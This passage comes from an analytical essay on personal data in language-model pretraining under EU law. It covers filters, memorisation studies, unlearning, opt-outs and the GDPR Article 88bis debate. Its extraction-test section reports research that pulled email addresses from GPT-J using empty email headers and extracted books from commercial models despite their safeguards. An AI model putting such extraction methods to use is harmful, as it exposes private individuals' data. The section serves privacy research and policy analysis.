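Synthetic text, which another model writes, may only partly avoid the problem. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs, describes models trained only on synthetic text. With equal computing power, they beat models trained on filtered web pages, and they used 10 to 140 times fewer tokens than comparable models. However, PleIAs produced the text from passages in a chosen seed corpus, and the models memorise what that corpus contains. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) likewise studies synthetic text made by rephrasing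 existing sources, which developers can mix with original web pages. A rephrased obituary, for example, still describes the same family. Synthetic data therefore help mainly because a developer can choose a small seed corpus and check it for personal details, which nobody can do with billions of pages. The model that writes the text may also have been trained on a web crawl, which would move part of the problem to an earlier stage.

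None of these teams trained one model with personal data and an otherwise identical model without it. The experiments show that developers can build a useful model from far less than the whole web, but they don't show how well a leading model would perform if it were trained without personal data.

### How much a filter misses

A developer can also keep the web pages and remove the identifiers, usually with regular expressions, which are search patterns for text with a fixed format. These work well on email addresses and bank account numbers but not on names, which have no fixed format. In *Hardening x402* (2026), a study of payment data, patterns found none of the names, and a language tool found 55 per cent. In *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), patterns caught 800 of 900 identifiers in 100 documents. The 100 they missed were all names of people who, like the brother, were not the document's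 main subject.

Tools that use a language model do better. Three such designs caught everything in the same test, but 100 documents are too few to show how well they would work on the web. They are also slower, and *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) calls them infeasibly slow for a pretraining corpus. That seems too strong for a large company. The fastest design typically took 13 milliseconds per document, so a thousand machines could process a billion such documents in under four hours. Web pages may be longer, and a crawl contains many more than a billion of them, but the obstacle is cost, which a court can weigh.

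In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model that marks personal data. It can also help clean training data, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). OpenAI (2026) reported that the filter found 98.1 per cent of the identifiers in one benchmark, a measure called recall, after correcting labels that it considered wrong. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the model on 32 datasets and measured much lower recall, between 28 and 85 per cent on the nine for which the study lists it. Part of the difference arises because Uppala counted a find only if the filter marked exactly the right characters. The filter handled email addresses and phone numbers best and names worst, and it failed almost completely on names in Farsi and Ukrainian.

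The table applies some of these rates to a corpus with one billion identifiers. The rates come from small and partly artificial datasets, so the results only indicate the scale.

| Recall | Source of the rate | Identifiers left |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Assumed | 10 million |
| 98.1% | OpenAI's own benchmark | 19 million |
| 85% | Uppala's best result | 150 million |
| 55% | Language tool, names in payment data | 450 million |
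| 28% | Uppala's worst result, names in English text | 720 million |

In a corpus with one billion identifiers, even a filter that finds 99 per cent of them, better than any of the rates in the larger tests, leaves ten million in place. A model trained on that corpus will not necessarily leak them all, because models mostly memorise text that appears several times. But a developer's claim to have "de-identified" its corpus is hard to assess unless the developer also states the filter's recall and the languages and types of data it covers.

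The figures also depend on what the testers count as personal data. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, relabelled two common benchmarks under a single set of definitions. For five types of identifier in one benchmark, 59 to 86 per cent of the examples marked in either the original or the new labels were marked only in the original, often because nothing in the sentence showed what a string of digits was. Their own detector covers twelve kinds of identifier, not including names.

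A filter of this kind would not recognise the post "my brother is back in hospital" as data about an identifiable man, because it contains no identifier. But anyone who knows whose account it came from can work out who he is. Removing the account name breaks that link, unless other details in the post restore it.

### Extraction tests

Researchers measure what a trained model has kept by prompting it and comparing its answers with the training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports such a test on GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters whose training data included the Enron emails, a bankrupt company's correspondence. The researchers prompted the model 5,000 times with only an empty email header. On average over three runs, its answers contained 374 different email addresses that appear in the Enron emails, about one for every thirteen prompts, and obtaining them required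 no special access or skill.

Comparing a model's output with the training data is essential, because a model asked to continue "please send an email to" will nearly always write something that looks like an address. It may also guess a real address, since a Jane Smith who works at a known company probably has one that follows the company's pattern. Phone numbers are better evidence of memorisation because nobody can derive them from a name. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) tests for memorisation using passages where a single name clearly belongs to an email address and a phone number, and controls for cues in the prompt.

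Researchers have found the most extensive memorisation in books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), researchers gave 14 models short passages from 200 books and calculated how likely each model was to continue them word for word. Most models had memorised little of many books, but Llama 3 and 3.1 70B appeared to have memorised most of several books and all of some. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers tested four commercial models on 14 books and extracted nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They warn against drawing general conclusions from so few books.

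These results show that safeguards on a commercial product do not always prevent extraction. They are poor evidence about private individuals, because a famous novel appears on the web many times, while a post about someone's brother may appear once. The study of email addresses is more relevant, but it concerns contact details. *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (2026) reports extraction rates for addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles, and cautions against applying them to health or financial data, which it did not test.

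Developers can reduce memorisation during training. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used Goldfish loss, which leaves a small share of tokens out of the training signal. The model is not trained to predict those tokens, so it cannot easily reproduce the whole passage. A calculation based on the 50 preceding tokens determines which ones to leave out. The researchers tested the method by adding passages from old books to the training corpus, up to 128 times each. The finished models reproduced all but 22 of the 10,672 passages no better than passages that were not in their training data.

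All 22 were well-known texts, such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, which the corpus also contained in other copies with different line breaks. A shift of one token changes the calculation, so the model can learn from one copy what the method hides in another. Personal details often circulate this way too, as when a staff page, a conference programme and a directory give the same phone number in different layouts. The test also used long passages of literature. A model that cannot recite a post might still answer a question about the person in it. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) describes a common measure of extraction that counts only exact reproduction.

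### Membership-inference tests

Membership inference tests whether a given text was in the training data, without trying to recover the text. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to the text. Some sentences are predictable even to a model that was not trained on them, so the strongest tests compare this probability with those from many reference models, some trained with the text and some without it.

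Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested models with up to a billion parameters, using one of the strongest methods for detecting whether a text was in the training data. The method worked, but in practical settings its score stayed below 0.7, meaning that, given one text from the training data and one from outside, it would identify the training text less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

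Developers can cite this as a sign that a single text leaves little trace in a model. But an average can hide a few texts that the model has memorised completely, and Hayes and colleagues found no simple relationship between the success of their test and other measures of privacy. The models were also small by current standards. A weak test is also a drawback for the people concerned. The Schleswig court remarked that people cannot find out whether a model was trained on their data, and if even researchers who can train their own reference models do little better than chance on most texts, an ordinary user cannot expect to prove it.

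### Does the model itself contain personal data?

The GDPR stops applying to a finished model that contains no personal data. If the model does contain personal data, storing, sharing and running it may count as processing, and people may demand access or erasure from everyone who holds a copy.

In July 2024, the Hamburg regulator said that language models do not contain personal data. It argued that a model stores fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them, not records about people, even if it sometimes produces a correct statement about someone. Two people who attended the Cologne hearing in May 2025 told Pesch that the regulator abandoned this position during the hearing.

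The law does not require personal data to be directly readable, and an encrypted customer list remains personal data for anyone who has the key. The thesis is right that nobody can open a model file and read off an address, but an empty email header was enough to extract personal data from GPT-J. A rule that no language model ever contains personal data is therefore wrong.

The Munich Regional Court rejected a similar argument under copyright law in November 2025, in a case that GEMA, the German society for music rights, brought against OpenAI. The judges found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, since simple prompts could retrieve them. They treated the lyrics' presence in the parameters as a reproduction, even though the parameters are only numbers. The ruling does not decide what counts as personal data, but it shows that a court can accept memorisation as a fact about the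 model and not only about its answers.

The opposite rule, that every model trained on personal data contains all of them, fits the evidence no better. Lyrics, like novels, appear on many pages, and models seem to retain little of most texts that appear only once. The European regulators' test, whether the likelihood of extraction is insignificant, therefore seems the most sensible. The result may differ between models, and between two people whose data are in the same corpus.

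Outsiders can rarely carry out that test. Researchers could verify the addresses from GPT-J because its training data are public, but most companies keep theirs secret. Pesch adds that without the training data it is hard to tell memorised information from invented information, and that people should worry more about the latter, because a false statement about a person also breaches the GDPR. Only the developer can establish whether its model is anonymous, so it is fair to make the developer prove that it is.

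### How strong the evidence is at each step

Technical evidence has little to do with whether a developer's aim is legitimate. On suitability, there is strong evidence that more text makes a better model, but weak evidence that any particular source improves it. The experiment on blocked pages suggests that a developer can often drop a source without making the model noticeably worse.

There is good evidence that a developer can build an adequate small model from licensed or opted-in-by-default text with far less intrusion than a full crawl, though Comma is weaker at everyday reasoning. There is no comparable evidence for the strongest models. Much depends on whether a court requires the alternative to be adequate or, like the Cologne judges, equally good. Under either test, a developer could supply better proof than a product manager's statement by training two small models, one with the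 disputed posts and one without, and publishing the difference. Pesch argues that companies could lawfully do such work for research purposes alone.

The evidence that models memorise repeated text is very strong, while the evidence about details that appear once is limited and mostly reassuring. The patients in example (a) may be at greater risk than this suggests, because someone with a chronic illness has nearly the same entries recorded after every visit. The Swiss method failed on this kind of repetition with small variations, and none of these extraction studies measured the risk for health records. In example (b), the woman's posts are probably safer if nobody has copied them. The information about her brother's illness might pass every filter and the model might still never output it, but neither he nor a court could check that without the company's help.

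## Whether opt-outs can work for pretraining

If people can't check what a model has retained about them, their best protection is to keep their data out of it. Several of the positions on training rely on opt-outs to let them do so. Taiwan's justices required one for health research, the Cologne judges used Meta's objection form to justify training on old posts, and the EU's governments cite the right to object as a safeguard in the Digital Omnibus. But an opt-out protects people only if they hear about it before training starts and it covers the text that describes them.

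### Who knows and who objects

After Meta had begun training, noyb (2025) commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. About 73 per cent had heard of the plans, but only 40 per cent of Instagram users remembered the in-app notification and 39 per cent of Facebook users remembered the email. Among people aged 16 to 30, 21 per cent remembered Meta informing them, compared with 48 per cent of those over 60. Seven per cent wanted Meta to use their data for AI training.

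Because noyb is campaigning against Meta's training, its figures need some care. It estimates that 68.5 million EU users never heard of the change, but 27 per cent of the 274 million users it counts would be about 74 million, and both numbers assume that other countries resemble Germany. Some people may have read the email and forgotten it, and many respondents who did not want the training may not have minded enough to fill in a form. The survey still casts doubt on the Cologne judges' view that Meta's announcement was enough for users to expect training on their later posts, because more than a quarter of respondents had not heard of the plans even after months of press coverage.

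England's health service counts its opt-outs, so it offers better evidence of how people use them. In 2021 it planned a new collection of GP records for planning and research, and campaigners urged patients to refuse. More than 107,000 people opted out in May and nearly 1.3 million in June, according to The Observer, cited in Kelly's *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out*. The government then stopped the rollout, as the Taipei Times reported when Taiwan's court ruled a year later. By November 2024 the total was 3,619,104 people, or 5.40 per cent of registered patients (NHS's *National Data Opt-Out*). More than a third of that total opted out in the two months when the plan was in the news. Taiwan's opt-out opened only in August 2025, and a comparable count is hard to find.

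Many people in Britain are wrong about whether they have opted out of sharing their patient data. In a survey of 1,279 UK adults in May 2026, 27 per cent thought they had, while the official rate was 5.62 per cent (Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*). Another 36 per cent did not know they could, and 21 per cent were unsure. The official rate covers only England, but that cannot explain so large a gap. Those who believed they had opted out were more likely than average to support using patient data to improve digital tools (42 per cent against 35). Someone who objects may therefore want a say and still approve of the use.

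England also has two opt-outs, which makes mistakes more likely. The national one covers research and planning. The other, which patients register with their GP, stops their GP records from leaving the practice. In 2021 the health service clearly signposted only the national one, according to medConfidential (2026). The national rate more than doubled, while the GP rate rose only from about 2.6 to 3.3 per cent, or about two million people. The pandemic collection of GP records excluded only patients with the GP opt-out. As a result, at least 1.6 million people had objected to research through the opt-out the health service signposted, but their GP records could still go into the data that trained Foresight.

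A low opt-out rate is poor evidence that people agree. medConfidential reports that nearly half of people say they would opt out after hearing a neutral description of the current rules. Polls overstate how many people would act, but the share who object is probably well above 5 per cent.

### Defaults for chats

Chatbot conversations should be an easier case, because the provider has an account for each user and can ask them directly. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 policies and related documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for *User Privacy and Large Language Models*. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, although Amazon's written policies did not mention this, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot. They found no clear way to opt out in the documents from Amazon and Meta. Four of the six also appeared to train on children's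 chats.

Most people never change a default setting, especially one they cannot see while using the product. The setting's wording can also discourage them from opting out. OpenAI labelled its setting "Improve the model for everyone", which the researchers think makes refusing seem selfish. By contrast, companies usually exclude business customers' chats unless the customer opts in. A developer that does this can hardly claim that asking first is impossible.

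Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only if the user had explicitly opted in. That August, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to choose whether to allow training, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The change covered only new or resumed chats. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise, and it excludes deleted chats from future training. In July 2026, its log of policy changes, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, confirmed that users could still control the setting.

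King and colleagues classify the new arrangement as training by default, while Anthropic describes it as a choice. Either way, everyone who kept using the service had to answer the question, which is a clear improvement on an email that most users do not remember. Whether their answer counts as consent under the GDPR depends on how the company presents the options, because consent requires a clear affirmative act and leaving on a switch that was already on does not qualify.

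### What other people wrote

On a social network, an objection covers only the objector's own posts, a gap that the Cologne judges acknowledged.

Suppose that 5 per cent of users object, each independently of the others, and that the company leaves out a post only if its author has objected. If 1,000 posts by other people name a user who has objected, about 950 of them stay in the training data. The other 50 or so are left out because their authors objected, so his own objection has no effect on any of the 1,000.

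A higher opt-out rate helps less than one might expect, because a single remaining post can reveal someone's illness. If a share *p* of authors opt out, and three different people have each mentioned the illness once, the chance that at least one mention stays in is 1 − *p*³.

| Share of authors whose posts stay out | Share of posts about him that stay in | Chance that at least one of three posts stays in |
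|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 80% | 99.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 93% | 7% | 19.6% |

The 5 per cent in the first row is roughly England's opt-out rate for health data, and the 50 per cent is close to the share of people who tell pollsters they would opt out. The last row shows a consent-based system in which only 7 per cent of users agree to the training, the share who told Gallup they wanted it. That system would protect third parties much better than any realistic opt-out, but only because the data would contain far fewer posts, and about one person in five would still be mentioned in it.

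In practice, objections are not independent. Friends and relatives talk to each other, so the people who write about an objector may be more likely than average to have objected too. If 30 per cent of them had, 70 per cent of the posts would remain. That is better than if objections were independent, but still a poor result for someone who did everything the company asked.

Copies cause a similar problem on the open web. Website owners can tell AI crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt, and *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* tested what happens when a developer obeys. The researchers took a large collection of web text and removed every site that blocked AI crawlers. The share of documents that had a run of 50 tokens in common with New York Times articles fell from 0.354 per cent to 0.267 per cent, so about three quarters of the overlap remained. Many of the remaining matches were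 articles that other sites had republished. A private person whose post someone has copied to another forum is in a weaker position than a newspaper with lawyers and a well-known address, and has no say in the robots.txt file, which only the site's owner controls.

A developer could keep a list of objectors' names and delete every text that contains one. This would remove many texts about other people with the same name and miss texts that refer to an objector without naming them, such as a post about "my brother". The developer would also have to store a list of people who wanted it to hold less data about them.

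Opt-outs work better for the insurer's files in example (a), because each record has an identity number and concerns one patient. The insurer can remove the whole record of a patient who opts out before handing over any data, as Taiwan's agency does.

### Objecting after training has begun

Eight days after Meta announced its training plan in April 2025, Ísland.is, Iceland's official information portal, warned people who wanted to object to act quickly (*Meta starts training its artificial intelligence using Europeans’ personal data*, 2025). The Norwegian Consumer Council complained that the start of training on 27 May acted as a deadline, although Article 21 lets people object at any time. According to Fortune (2025), Meta said that users could object at any time and that it would honour every form. The form did stay open, but an objection after 27 May could only affect later training. On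 the day training began, the Hamburg data protection authority (2025) told users that training data are "irrevocably incorporated" into a model and that current technology cannot remove their influence.

A post's effect is hard to remove after training because each adjustment to the model's parameters builds on all the earlier ones. The effect is spread over billions of parameters and mixed with the effects of everything that came later. The developer can delete the post from its corpus, but the model has no separate entry for it. Subtracting the original adjustment would not work either, because every later adjustment would have been slightly different without it.

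Exact unlearning solves this by retraining the model without the data. The new model never used the post, so nobody needs to test whether the removal succeeded. However, the developer has to pay for the whole training run again, and another objection may arrive the next day. Developers can reduce the cost by training separate parts of a model on separate data, so that they need to discard or retrain only one part. King and colleagues mention that the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute, has built models that let data owners decide when their data is active. This approach may suit a publisher or a hospital with a large archive. It is much less suitable for a social network with hundreds of millions of members, because one person's posts are too few to train a useful part of a model.

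Approximate unlearning slightly adjusts the finished model, for example by making the unwanted text less probable while trying to preserve everything else. This takes far less computation than retraining, but the developer cannot prove that the result matches a model that never used the text. A model may stop producing a phone number for the testers' prompts but still produce it for other prompts. Brief further training on related text may also restore the number, and anyone can do that if the weights are downloadable.

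Testing whether unlearning worked is especially hard when an ordinary person wants a single post removed. Hayes and colleagues found that even a strong membership-inference test often cannot determine whether a given text was in the training data. If the test cannot detect the post before unlearning, it cannot show afterwards that the unlearning worked. Someone who asks for a widely copied phone number to be removed is more likely to get a meaningful answer, because a tester can first show that the model reproduces it.

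In practice, people who object late have to wait for the next model. If the developer trains one a year, the wait is six months on average, and the old model may stay in use for years after that. Under the interim rules of Taiwan's National Health Insurance Administration (健保署), an approved opt-out takes effect on the 5th or the 20th of the month.

### What opt-outs cost the developer

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* also measured how much performance developers lose by respecting the robots.txt files. A small model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5 on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, while one trained without the blocked sites, on a collection 8 per cent smaller, averaged 42.8. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, as if the whole industry had opted out, the average was 42.6. Performance on questions about recent events did not fall either, which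 the researchers attribute to other sites repeating the news.

Medicine was the exception. The researchers took a model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens from permitted sites and trained it on another 100 billion, once with the blocked medical sites and once without them. With those sites, its score on questions about biomedical research rose from 61.4 to 63.0, and on questions about health and science from 44.5 to 46.9. The model trained without the blocked sites also did worse on facts from tables and lists and on spotting false claims.

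These models are small, and the researchers leave open whether the gap grows with size. Personal objections would also remove a different kind of text from the blocked sites in the experiment, which are often news and science publishers. People who object to social network training are scattered among all users. If 5 per cent of users object and they write much like everyone else, the developer loses about 5 per cent of a large and repetitive collection. That loss should matter even less than the 8 per cent in the experiment, unless the objectors are concentrated in a small language or region.

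English health researchers have long argued that even 3 or 5 per cent of patients opting out would ruin their studies. medConfidential replies that projects looking for such damage rarely find any, and that opt-out rates are much the same in rich and poor areas. medConfidential is a campaign group, and studies of rare diseases may be more sensitive to opt-outs than it acknowledges. But after so many years, those who predict serious damage should be able to document some.

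So developers cannot easily claim "compelling" reasons under Article 21 to refuse an objection made before training. But an opt-out is a small burden mostly because few people use it. A consent rule that kept 7 per cent of posts would be a far larger one, and none of these experiments measures how large.

Because republished articles contain the same facts, a developer can do without the original source, and someone who objects to the use of one source may achieve little.

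### What a court could order

Poor notice is the easiest defect for a court to fix. It could allow training only after the company has asked each user in an on-screen prompt that they must answer, as Anthropic did. It could also require an independent survey before training starts to check that people understand. A longer period than Meta's six weeks would help, but time alone does little, as the English figures show. People objected in large numbers when they heard about the plan repeatedly, so a court should require several reminders during the period.

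A court could require an opt-in instead of an opt-out for some data, most obviously private chats, children's data and special-category data. King and colleagues report that Google trains on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opt in, so such a rule is workable where the provider knows the user's age. It is harder to apply to sensitive details inside ordinary posts, because the company must first find them.

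Courts can only partly solve the problem of late objections. They could require a pause before every training run, the removal of objectors' data from the next model and a date by which the developer must retire the current one. They could also order a company to delete a model it trained unlawfully. The US Federal Trade Commission has made three companies delete data and algorithms, though none was a large developer of language models. But ordering a developer to destroy a lawfully trained model because one person objected late would hardly be proportionate, and no order can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

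A court could not solve the third-party problem by changing the notice, the form or the deadline. It could make the company accept objections from people without an account, as Brazil's regulator did with Meta, but the brother in example (b) would still have to discover his sister's post. Only a rule that keeps such posts out of training would protect him if he did nothing. That rule would limit the data and apply equally to people who never heard of the opt-out.

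For a web crawl, a court could require developers to obey robots.txt files and keep a central list of people who object. But most people whose data is in a crawl would get no notice and do not control the pages that mention them. A court that lets a developer train on such pages therefore has to find the training proportionate even for people who had no real chance to object.

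## Whether courts or legislatures should set the balance for private developers

Someone would have to write a rule to keep the brother in example (b) out of the training data without any action on his part. Constitutional rights primarily bind the state, and most of the developers are private companies. So far, judges and regulators have weighed the companies' interests under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, which doesn't mention AI. Since November 2025, the EU institutions have been debating whether to add a clause on AI.

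### How constitutional rights reach a company

Fundamental rights usually bind private developers through a statute. The EU legislature passed the GDPR partly to carry out the Charter's right to data protection, so a company that breaks the GDPR is liable under that statute, and judges interpret its open terms in light of the Charter.

The other route, which German lawyers call indirect effect, needs no special statute. Judges deciding a dispute between two private parties interpret ordinary private law so that it respects both sides' fundamental rights. The Federal Constitutional Court explained what this means for personal data in its 2019 ruling *Right to be forgotten I*. The claimant had been convicted of murder, and the magazine *Der Spiegel* had named him in its reports in the early 1980s. From 1999 those reports were free to read in its online archive, and after his release they still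 appeared among the first results in a search for his name. He sued, and Germany's highest civil court sided with the magazine.

The constitutional judges overturned that decision. A publisher may put old reports online without checking them first, but once someone named in a report complains, the courts must consider intermediate measures, such as keeping the report in the archive but preventing searches for that person's name from finding it.

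They also explained how informational self-determination changes when the data user is private. Against the state, a person can demand a clear statute with a precise purpose for every use. A private company needs no such statute, because it has freedoms of its own. Against a company, the right gives people a say in how and in what context it may use their data, and a court decides how much of a say by weighing both sides' interests.

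The difference between a company's duties and the state's shrinks as the company grows more powerful. The judges observed that people can hardly avoid handing over data to dominant companies if they want to take part in social life, and that opaque algorithms may recombine those data in unforeseeable ways. Where a company is as dominant as the state, or provides the framework for public communication, its duties can come close to the state's or even match them. This reasoning fits the social network in example (b) quite well, but it fits a start-up that trains on a licensed archive much less well.

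These remarks did not decide the case, which concerned press reports rather than opaque processing. In a companion ruling the same day, about a Google search result, the court held that it applies the EU Charter instead of the German constitution where EU law is fully harmonised, and much of the GDPR is. A German judge hearing a case about training would therefore start from the Charter and the CJEU's rulings, and could use the 2019 remarks only as an argument about how much weight power should carry.

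Indirect effect lets judges protect people when the legislature has not acted, but only in the dispute before them. The man with the old conviction knew which magazine to sue, but people whose details are in a training corpus usually don't know whom to sue.

### The American contrast

The United States has no general constitutional proportionality review. The federal constitution's protection against searches restrains the government, so a company that trains on people's posts does not violate it. A developer could also use the constitution to challenge a state law against training, by arguing that the law burdens speech. The Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law for that reason in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). The law had barred drug companies from using pharmacy records of doctors' prescriptions in their marketing unless the doctors consented.

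California comes closest to the European approach. Its supreme court held in 1994 that the privacy right in the state constitution also binds private organisations. Its consumer privacy statute requires a business's use of personal information to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose of collection, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context. Under the regulations, whether a use meets this test depends on what consumers reasonably expect, the minimum information the purpose needs, the possible harm to people and the safeguards that reduce it. A use that fails the test requires the consumer's consent.

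The California statute's wording resembles the four steps, but the statute excludes "publicly available" information. This includes what people have made public themselves and what they told someone who then made it available, unless they restricted it to a specific audience. The brother told his sister he was ill and probably did not say whom she could tell, so his illness might fall outside the statute, while in Europe it is the item that gives the company the most trouble.

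### From Article 88c to Article 88bis

The Commission's November 2025 proposal would add an Article 88c to the GDPR, recognising the development and operation of AI as a potential legitimate interest. According to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*, developers would still have to show that the processing was necessary and pass a balancing test. They would also have to minimise the data they use, be transparent and give people an "unconditional" right to object.

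In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion. According to the software company SealMetrics, they accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI development, as the EDPB had in its 2024 opinion, but asked for stronger safeguards on web scraping, objections and children's data. They objected more strongly to the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, which the Council later dropped.

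The member states were divided. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Latvia argued that an exception for a single technology undermines the GDPR's technological neutrality, the principle that the same rules apply whatever tools a controller uses. Cyprus, which chaired the Council until the end of June, circulated the *Presidency revised compromise text* in April. By early June, the draft no longer contained Article 88c. Denmark objected to the removal in the *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), writing that it was hard to see any real simplification left for AI.

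Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, favored reform but objected to the Council's approach. He argued that cutting the statute and lengthening the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, gave more power to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary.

The Council was due to agree its position at the end of June, but it took the item off the agenda after a group of states led by Germany asked for more time, according to the Czech industry association AAVIT. Ireland took over the chair in July, and by September a leaked Irish draft had brought the clause back, renumbered as Article 88bis. In *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), the European Trade Union Committee for Education urged governments to reject it because it would let large companies train on students' and teachers' data. The Council adopted a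 version of the clause on 21 October.

| Draft | Clause on AI and legitimate interest | Sensitive data in training |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, November 2025 | Article 88c, with a balancing test and an unconditional right to object | Allowed where removal is not feasible |
| Cypriot presidency, May and June 2026 | Removed | Exception excludes data from prompts; data that cannot be erased must be protected from further use |
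| Council position, October 2026 | Article 88bis, with safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 | Incidental data only; delete them, or keep them out of outputs and away from third parties |

The entry on prompts comes from Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. Prompts, the text users type into a chatbot, often concern their health, so that limit would have mattered to many people.

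The Commission's version gave people an unconditional right to object, so a company would have to stop processing their data when asked. The Council's version seems to lack this safeguard, and Article 21 lets a company refuse for compelling reasons. Governments that presented the right to object as a concession to critics adopted a weaker right than the Commission had offered.

### Does case-by-case balancing survive?

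*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the adopted text, in which Article 88bis allows a company to process personal data to develop and operate an AI system or model on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), without consent. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. Cornelißen concludes that the weighing of interests remains, because it is part of Article 6(1)(f).

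noyb reads the same text as a presumption that the company's interest prevails, and dismisses the safeguards as duties that already apply. noyb's *KI* (2026), written about the September draft, went further and said that companies would no longer have to weigh interests in the individual case.

According to White, the Council says the change clarifies the legal basis for AI training and the duty to keep safeguards in place. Ireland's foreign minister, Helen McEntee, said the agreement would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy" (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026).

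Cornelißen's reading of the law is the better one. A clause that refers companies to Article 6(1)(f) refers them to the whole provision, including necessity and the condition that people's rights do not override the interest. The CJEU also has reason to read it that way. In 2011 and 2016, in cases on Spanish and German laws, it held that a national law may not settle the balance in advance for whole categories of data without leaving room for a different result in a particular case. Because those rulings concerned national laws, they do not directly bind the EU legislature. The laws were too strict on companies, but the reasoning applies equally to a rule that is too generous.

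noyb is right about what would probably happen in practice. The Cologne judges gave Meta's commercial interest extra weight on the strength of a general sentence in the AI Act's preamble about European leadership in AI. An article in the GDPR itself would carry far more weight, and judges in urgent proceedings with thin evidence would be tempted to treat it as settling the matter. Its claim that the safeguards add nothing is slightly too strong, because Article 21 now covers only processing for a legitimate interest or a public task. If Cornelißen is right that the new text extends it to every legal basis, people could also object when a company relies on its contract with them.

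The exception for special-category data would change more. The Cologne and Schleswig courts currently disagree about whether Article 9 forbids training on a post like the one about the brother's illness. Under the Council's text, sensitive data may remain in the corpus only if the company did not set out to collect them. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

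The company could then include the sister's post without breaking the law at that moment, as the Cologne judges thought. But if its own filters found the post, it would have to remove it, even if the brother had not asked. The weakness is that a company that looks less carefully would find less and so have less to remove. A legislature could fix this by requiring a stated level of detection, tested by someone outside the company. The exception would not cover the insurer's files in example (a), because a developer would want them for their diagnoses.

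The drafts also bear on the argument that pretraining counts as research. The presidency of the Council of the EU proposed, in a note to the member states, to define scientific research by principles such as independence, contribution to the public interest and verifiable results. A company that trains a product in secret would have trouble meeting that definition.

### How Germany voted, and what happens next

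noyb wrote that the Council approved the text "with the support of Germany". Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Cornelißen repeats this but takes it from Rudl, so it is not a second confirmation, and neither side relies on an official tally.

Rudl's report is more specific, and the rest of the record makes it plausible. Germany had been asking for a larger reform all year. In March, its comments in *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) proposed exempting smaller companies and low-risk processing from the GDPR where EU law permits. In late September it delayed a vote to press for a similar idea, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). noyb itself published drafting suggestions from Germany that would have cut people's rights to information and correction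 against AI companies. Germany's objections in October concerned trade secrets and cookie rules, among other things. It probably voted against the package while supporting the AI clause, so a vote against the package would not show that it opposed the clause.

According to Ströbele Romero, Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to the clause on grounds of technological neutrality. Spain also opposed it, wanting companies to keep justifying any use of real data and to anonymise the data.

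The European Parliament has yet to take a position and still aims to settle one in February 2027. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June, which largely kept the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Other members then tabled more than 1,500 amendments. The two lead negotiators disagree publicly. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, says there can be no compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla of the centre-right EPP argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data.

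Companies in at least one sector are less enthusiastic about using personal data for AI than the debate suggests. Kitson (2026) reports in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* that 64 per cent of 114 senior compliance professionals surveyed in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations develop and run AI on personal data without consent. Their job is to apply the GDPR, which may explain some of the result.

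### Reviewing the statute under the Charter

If the clause became law, judges could still review it. Article 52(1) of the Charter requires any limit on a fundamental right to be provided for by law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate. The limit must also genuinely serve a general interest recognised by the EU or protect other people's rights. This is the constitutional version of the test, applied to the EU legislature instead of a state.

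A member state or an EU institution could ask the CJEU to annul the clause within two months of its publication. Individuals can rarely do so. They would sue a developer in a national court, argue that the clause is invalid, and hope that the judges refer the question to the CJEU, because only the CJEU may declare an EU law invalid. *Digital Rights Ireland* reached the CJEU through such a referral, and the judgment came eight years after the legislature passed the directive.

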